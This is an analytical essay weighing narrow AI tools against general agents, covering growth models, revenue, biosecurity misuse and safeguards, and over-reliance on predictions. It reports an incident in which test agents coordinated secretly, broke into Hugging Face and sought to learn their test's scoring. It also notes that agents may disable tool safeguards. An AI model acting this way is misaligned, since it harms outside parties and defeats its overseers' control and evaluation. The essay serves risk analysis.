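On average, Agent World's economy is 3.55 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. But a small number of simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. Using the median growth rates gives a much smaller ratio:

1.046²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.65

A 65% larger economy would still be a very large gain. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations, because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

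Sytsma presents Tool World and Agent World as extremes, not predictions, and his assumptions favour agents. He assumes that people have solved alignment, that the economy adapts without disruption, and that one AI researcher contributes 0.1 to 0.9 times as much as a human in Tool World and 1 to 20 times as much in Agent World. He also makes the size of the human population limit growth in Tool World, which he says makes its slower growth unsurprising.

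His results therefore compare fairly weak tools with powerful agents that do what people want. They suggest that relying on narrow tools alone would mean giving up a lot of growth if safe agents were available. They don't show how well an economy would do with Scientist AI or Karnofsky's general tool, which might contribute far more to research than a typical human.

Sytsma also found that growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they made up at least 90%, growth by 2045 was 25 or more percentage points higher than in Tool World. In his model, discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates, and only a huge number of agents can overcome this. If he is right, a compromise in which people still do most of the research would lose most of the extra growth. But these results come from his simulations with the most extreme assumptions,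 so they are a poor guide to how much growth a cautious policy would give up.

### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

Google DeepMind's staffing decisions might show whether it expects more from narrow tools or from general systems. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in summer 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members left the company, including John Jumper, who announced in June that he was joining Anthropic. Others moved to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company, or to other Google projects. DeepMind told Randolph that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier.

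John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, was not surprised that the AlphaFold team broke up. He said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had then succeeded. His comments suggest that the team broke up because it had finished its job. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work, and the public database and prediction server are still available.

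However, Moult also said that a series of related problems remain unsolved, including how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them. A company that expected narrow systems to produce its best results might have kept the team together to work on these problems. Jumper's move to a company that builds general models also fits the idea that talent is shifting away from narrow systems. But the researchers who went to Isomorphic Labs still work close to AlphaFold's original field, and one scientist's change of employer is weak evidence of a trend.

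The explanation that the team had finished its mission fits the known facts somewhat better, especially since many of the moves were gradual. Biologists can also keep using AlphaFold's predictions after its makers have moved on, which is an advantage of narrow tools. But what happened to one team can't show whether society would benefit more from tools or agents, because a company also considers what it can sell and what its competitors are doing.

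### Why revenue is a poor measure of benefit

Revenue depends on price as well as benefit. Comparing general agents with AlphaFold by revenue would heavily favor the agents, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their general models and agents, while anyone can look up a structure in AlphaFold's database for free.

Suppose a free tool saves each of 100,000 researchers $1,000 a year, and an agent that costs $900 a year saves each of 100,000 customers the same amount:

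| | Savings for users | Revenue | Users' gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tool | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Paid agent | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million |

The two products save people the same amount, but only the agent earns revenue. The $90 million is a payment from customers to the company, so it affects who receives the benefit but not its size. To find the benefit to society, we would also have to subtract the cost of running each product.

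Revenue also leaves out benefits to people who never deal with the seller. Erdil and Barnett write that most of the value of R&D goes to others rather than the company that pays for it. If an AlphaFold prediction leads to a drug ten years later, patients will pay the drug company, and DeepMind may receive nothing. Revenue can also exaggerate social benefit. A trading firm might pay a lot for an agent that reacts slightly faster than its rivals' agents, although most of its profit would come at the rivals' expense.

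Customers who keep paying $900 for an agent probably think it is worth at least that much to them, while someone who downloads a free protein structure may never use it. High revenue is therefore good evidence that agents are useful to their buyers, but revenue alone can't show whether agents benefit society more than AlphaFold does.

### The cost of delay and what it might buy

Sytsma estimates that having agents one year earlier could be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, though he stresses the uncertainty. He also calculates that using only tools until 2045 would be justified only if they provided benefits that his model leaves out, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how strongly people dislike risk.

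This makes it possible to estimate roughly how much safer a delay would have to make the world. Delay is worthwhile if:

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > cost of delay

For a catastrophe that would destroy the equivalent of 100 years of GDP, delaying until 2045 would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability by more than 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Bengio and his co-authors cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Delay would be worthwhile if it removed a third of a 10% risk. Someone who thought the total risk was only 1% would conclude that delay wasn't worthwhile, unless they valued humanity's survival at far more than 100 years of GDP.

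These sums leave out the people who would die waiting. If a treatment would save a million lives a year and agents could deliver it five years sooner, doing without agents would lead to five million more deaths. Nobody can say how large the actual loss would be, because it depends on which treatments agents would find and how long trials would still take.

Delaying general agents could give people time to learn how to make them safe. Sytsma cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that gradual adoption can be the best policy for a technology that might cause disasters, because people learn about the risks as they go. Tools could also help with safety research. Karnofsky thought a general tool might be so useful for designing safe goals that it would make earlier work on the problem irrelevant, and Bengio and his co-authors hope to use Scientist AI in a similar way. But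 waiting brings little benefit if nobody does this research, or if other developers build agents anyway. It also leaves the risk that people will misuse the tools.

The claim that AI tools and human experts could replace general agents is hard to defend for narrow tools like AlphaFold, because many valuable problems lack the data such tools need and most ordinary work has no fixed input and output. The claim is more plausible for general systems that answer questions and make plans but leave the actions to people. So far, though, the case for these systems rests mainly on proposals and on economic models that assume tools are weak. A better test would be to give experts with the best non-agentic tools the same research problems, budget and deadline as a team of agents, and have independent judges compare the results. If the experts came close, people could avoid much of the risk from general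 agents with only a modest loss in research results.

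## Is a system without goals safe?

People who want to delay general agents assume that the tools they would use in the meantime are safer. An AI system can contribute to harm in three main ways:

1. The system pursues something its operators don't want.
2. A person uses the system to do harm.
3. People trust an output that is wrong.

An AI system can cause harm by pursuing the wrong outcome, by being misused, or by making a wrong prediction that someone relies on. Only the first requires the system to have a goal. AlphaFold doesn't select its outputs to bring anything about, so it can't pursue the wrong outcome, however accurate it becomes. The other two can happen with a system that has no goals, because the people using it have their own. A poisoner may use it to do harm, and a doctor who acts on a wrong prediction may be trying to help.

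A system without goals may even be slightly easier to misuse. A well-aligned assistant could refuse to help someone who wanted to poison people. AlphaFold receives only a sequence, with no information about who sent it or why, so it returns a structure to anyone. Developers can train a model to refuse certain inputs, but this only helps when the input reveals the purpose.

### Harmful uses of design tools

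The best-known demonstration of misuse involved a drug-discovery model that normally helps chemists avoid toxic molecules. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues showed that people could use it to propose toxic molecules instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. The people running the model had changed what they asked for, but the model had no more of a goal than before.

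*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the resulting fears unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. A list of predicted molecules is also far from being a weapon, just as GNoME's list of crystals is far from being a battery. Still, a model that can recognise toxicity well enough to avoid it can also help someone look for toxic molecules, so designing it for a harmless purpose offers little protection against later misuse.

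Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order encodes a known hazardous protein. A second study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), tested whether this software would recognise versions of these proteins that AI had redesigned. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants on a computer, and thousands passed the screening.

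The researchers then helped the software's makers improve it. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The variants were only predictions, so it is unclear how the real proteins would behave. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) gave four updated tools a harder version of the test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft and took part in the first study, still sees an urgent need for other ways of screening.

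Unlike safeguards inside a model, screening can catch a dangerous order whichever model produced the design. But it protects only against people who order from companies that use it.

### How much do these tools raise the risk?

A US National Academies committee concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) that biological design tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, which would probably cause local harm rather than an epidemic. The tools were much less able to predict what makes a virus spread or cause disease, and none could design a new virus. The committee also considered physical production a major barrier, since a design can't harm anyone until someone makes it.

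The committee's finding about viruses was partly out of date in less than a year. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI model to generate hundreds of virus genomes, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory, according to Common Dreams. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the researchers started from a known virus. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in an experiment. But the committee's finding dated so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on today's limits for long.

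The risk also varies a lot between tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 13 were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up). The other 29 received neither rating. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open source, or eight of the 13 rated Red.

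Most of these tools are hard to use. A user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret the results, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains. The Forum, an association of AI companies, worries that agents could do these tasks for people who lack the training. In June 2026 RAND published tests of how well seven agents chose suitable biological tools, along with closer studies of how they operated two of the tools. The Forum cites RAND's research as evidence that agents can already manage the first steps.

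Laboratory skill seems harder to replace. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial in which 153 people with little experience of biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Only four people with access to chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. One of the researchers said the chatbots often gave plausible but wrong answers. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a small benefit from chatbots, and the ones it used dated from mid-2025.

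Novices gain more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as people with only the internet. Together, these results suggest that AI has done more to help novices use design tools than to help them make what those tools design.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, an openly available model that generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, as Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports. This left the model poor at tasks involving such viruses. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which other researchers got around the exclusion and gave the model a modest ability in one of the missing areas. They conclude that withholding data alone is not enough.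 Getting around the exclusion still takes effort and expertise, so it may stop an amateur, but it also leaves vaccine researchers without a model that works well on the viruses they study.

Other developers limit access. Google DeepMind offers AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, only to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Isomorphic Labs has not released its successor to AlphaFold 3, probably for commercial reasons. This keeps the model away from malicious users, but Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that scientists who build open tools must also guess how to match it.

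Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a compromise in which trusted partners get access to its newest systems for work such as designing vaccines. The company is also adapting its watermarking technology to biology, so that DNA companies could recognise AI-designed sequences. The announcement gives no test results for either measure.

Safeguards like these are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many tools pose little danger, and Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* notes that the most capable models, including AlphaFold 3, tend to have more safeguards. The eight open tools in RAND's highest category are more concerning. The safety report adds that developers have not thoroughly tested many of the safeguards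 and users can remove some of them from models they download.

*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that checking the content of requests works poorly in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes checking the users as well, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists, much as banks verify their customers. This would provide information about who is asking, which AlphaFold lacks. But the checks would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, and an insider with good credentials would pass them.

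No safeguard works equally well against everyone. A RAND report from August 2026 finds that limits on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources, but a state could get around them (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*). RAND therefore recommends combining nine measures, including some that detect suspicious patterns across several companies. Safeguards on narrow tools can realistically make misuse difficult for most people, but they can't prevent it entirely.

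### How a wrong prediction becomes a decision

An honest user can also cause harm by trusting a prediction too much. In a hypothetical case, a scientist wants to know whether a mutation explains a patient's illness. She enters the mutated sequence into AlphaFold 2, which tends to predict almost the same structure for a mutated protein as for the natural one. It does so here, with a confidence score of 92. She concludes that the mutation does little damage and records it in a database as probably harmless. A year later a doctor finds the entry, which doesn't mention AlphaFold, and starts looking for another cause.

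The scientist mistakenly treated the score as evidence of whether the mutation causes disease. The score estimates how closely the predicted structure would match an experimental one, but a mutation can cause disease without changing a protein's shape much. The doctor then saw only the conclusion in the database, without the remaining signs of doubt.

Confidence scores can also mislead when a decision depends on several parts of a prediction at once. About one in ten of AlphaFold's most confident residues is more than 2 Å out of place. Suppose a drug has to fit a pocket formed by ten such residues. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one was badly placed would be:

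1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Errors in neighbouring residues probably occur together, so the chance that the pocket is right is between 10% and 65%. A chemist who reads "90% of residues are right" as "the pocket is 90% likely to be right" may therefore be far too confident.

An experiment is a stronger check, but it costs money. It is worth doing if:

probability of error × loss from acting on the error > cost of the experiment

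If the predicted pocket has a 30% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste $1 million of chemistry, the expected loss is $300,000. An experimental structure costs around $100,000, so the chemist should get one first. If an idea costs $5,000 to try in the laboratory, it makes more sense to try it without a structure. Even imperfect confidence scores help people decide which predictions to test. Biologists seem to keep checking, since they have continued to solve structures at the same rate as before AlphaFold.

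Forecasters can't run an experiment on tomorrow's weather, but they can compare an AI model's forecast with a physical model's. Suppose each model badly misplaces 10% of storms. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 1% of storms, so when one was wrong, the forecaster would usually see the two disagree. But the models often start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, and an error in that estimate can make both forecasts wrong. Comparing them is still useful because they have different weaknesses, as their forecasts of record-breaking heat show.

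All these checks work only if people use them. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes early findings that dependence on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's results without enough scrutiny. The findings concern AI tools in general, and it isn't clear how strongly they apply to trained forecasters or structural biologists. But accuracy could make the problem worse, because someone who has checked a model 50 times and found it right every time has good reason to skip the next check, which might have caught an error.

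Doubtful output can reach the scientific literature, as it did when the A-Lab team published its software's disputed identifications in *Nature*. The formal correction took more than two years. A-Lab has some agency, but the mistake was in the analysis and didn't depend on that agency.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first source of harm. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the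 test's scoring worked.

Only a system that pursues a goal can fail this way. The agents had a task, and they broke into another company to find out more about how it was scored. No malicious user had to suggest it. When GraphCast misplaces a hurricane, the error affects nothing outside the forecast until someone acts on it, and the model doesn't try to get around the people who check its work.

GraphCast couldn't attack anyone even if it had a goal, because it can only produce weather forecasts. The agents could write code, send messages and use a network. The contrast with Hugging Face therefore doesn't show whether GraphCast is safe because it has no goals or because its means of acting are so limited.

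### Where has the safety come from?

The table compares four possible reasons why narrow systems have caused little known harm.

| | Unwanted goals | Misuse | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No goals** | Removes the problem | No protection | No protection |
| **Limited capability** | Limits the damage | Limits what people can design | Makes errors more common |
| **Limited access** | Little protection once the system is running | Stops some users | Little protection |
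| **Human checking** | May catch bad actions in time | Catches some dangerous orders | Catches many errors |

RAND's ratings help separate the first two rows for misuse. As far as we can tell, nearly all of the 57 tools make a prediction or a design on request and so lack goals, yet RAND's concern about them ranges from slight to high. The difference must come mostly from what the tools can do and who can get them. A weather model is safer than a tool for designing toxins, although neither has goals.

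A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. AlphaFold has had about three million users and no widely known case of serious misuse. If each user had a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of no disasters among N users would be (1 − p)ᴺ. With three million users, this stays above 5% for any p up to about one in a million. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that would produce about three disasters among the next three million users. The risk from AlphaFold is probably much lower, because a protein's shape is only a small part of what an attacker would need. But this reasoning depends on AlphaFold's limited capability, so it won't carry over to a more powerful design tool.

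Human checking may be the most important protection, and it is also the easiest to lose. *From capability uplift to capability governance* argues that risk depends on how models, agents, laboratories and DNA suppliers connect, rather than on any single model. At present, a person usually checks a design tool's output before it reaches the laboratory. If an agent chooses the tool, runs it and sends the result to an automated laboratory, the overall system has goals even though the tool has none. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools won't be enough in such cases, because agents may ignore or disable them. It recommends testing agents and biological tools together, and requiring human review for the riskiest work.
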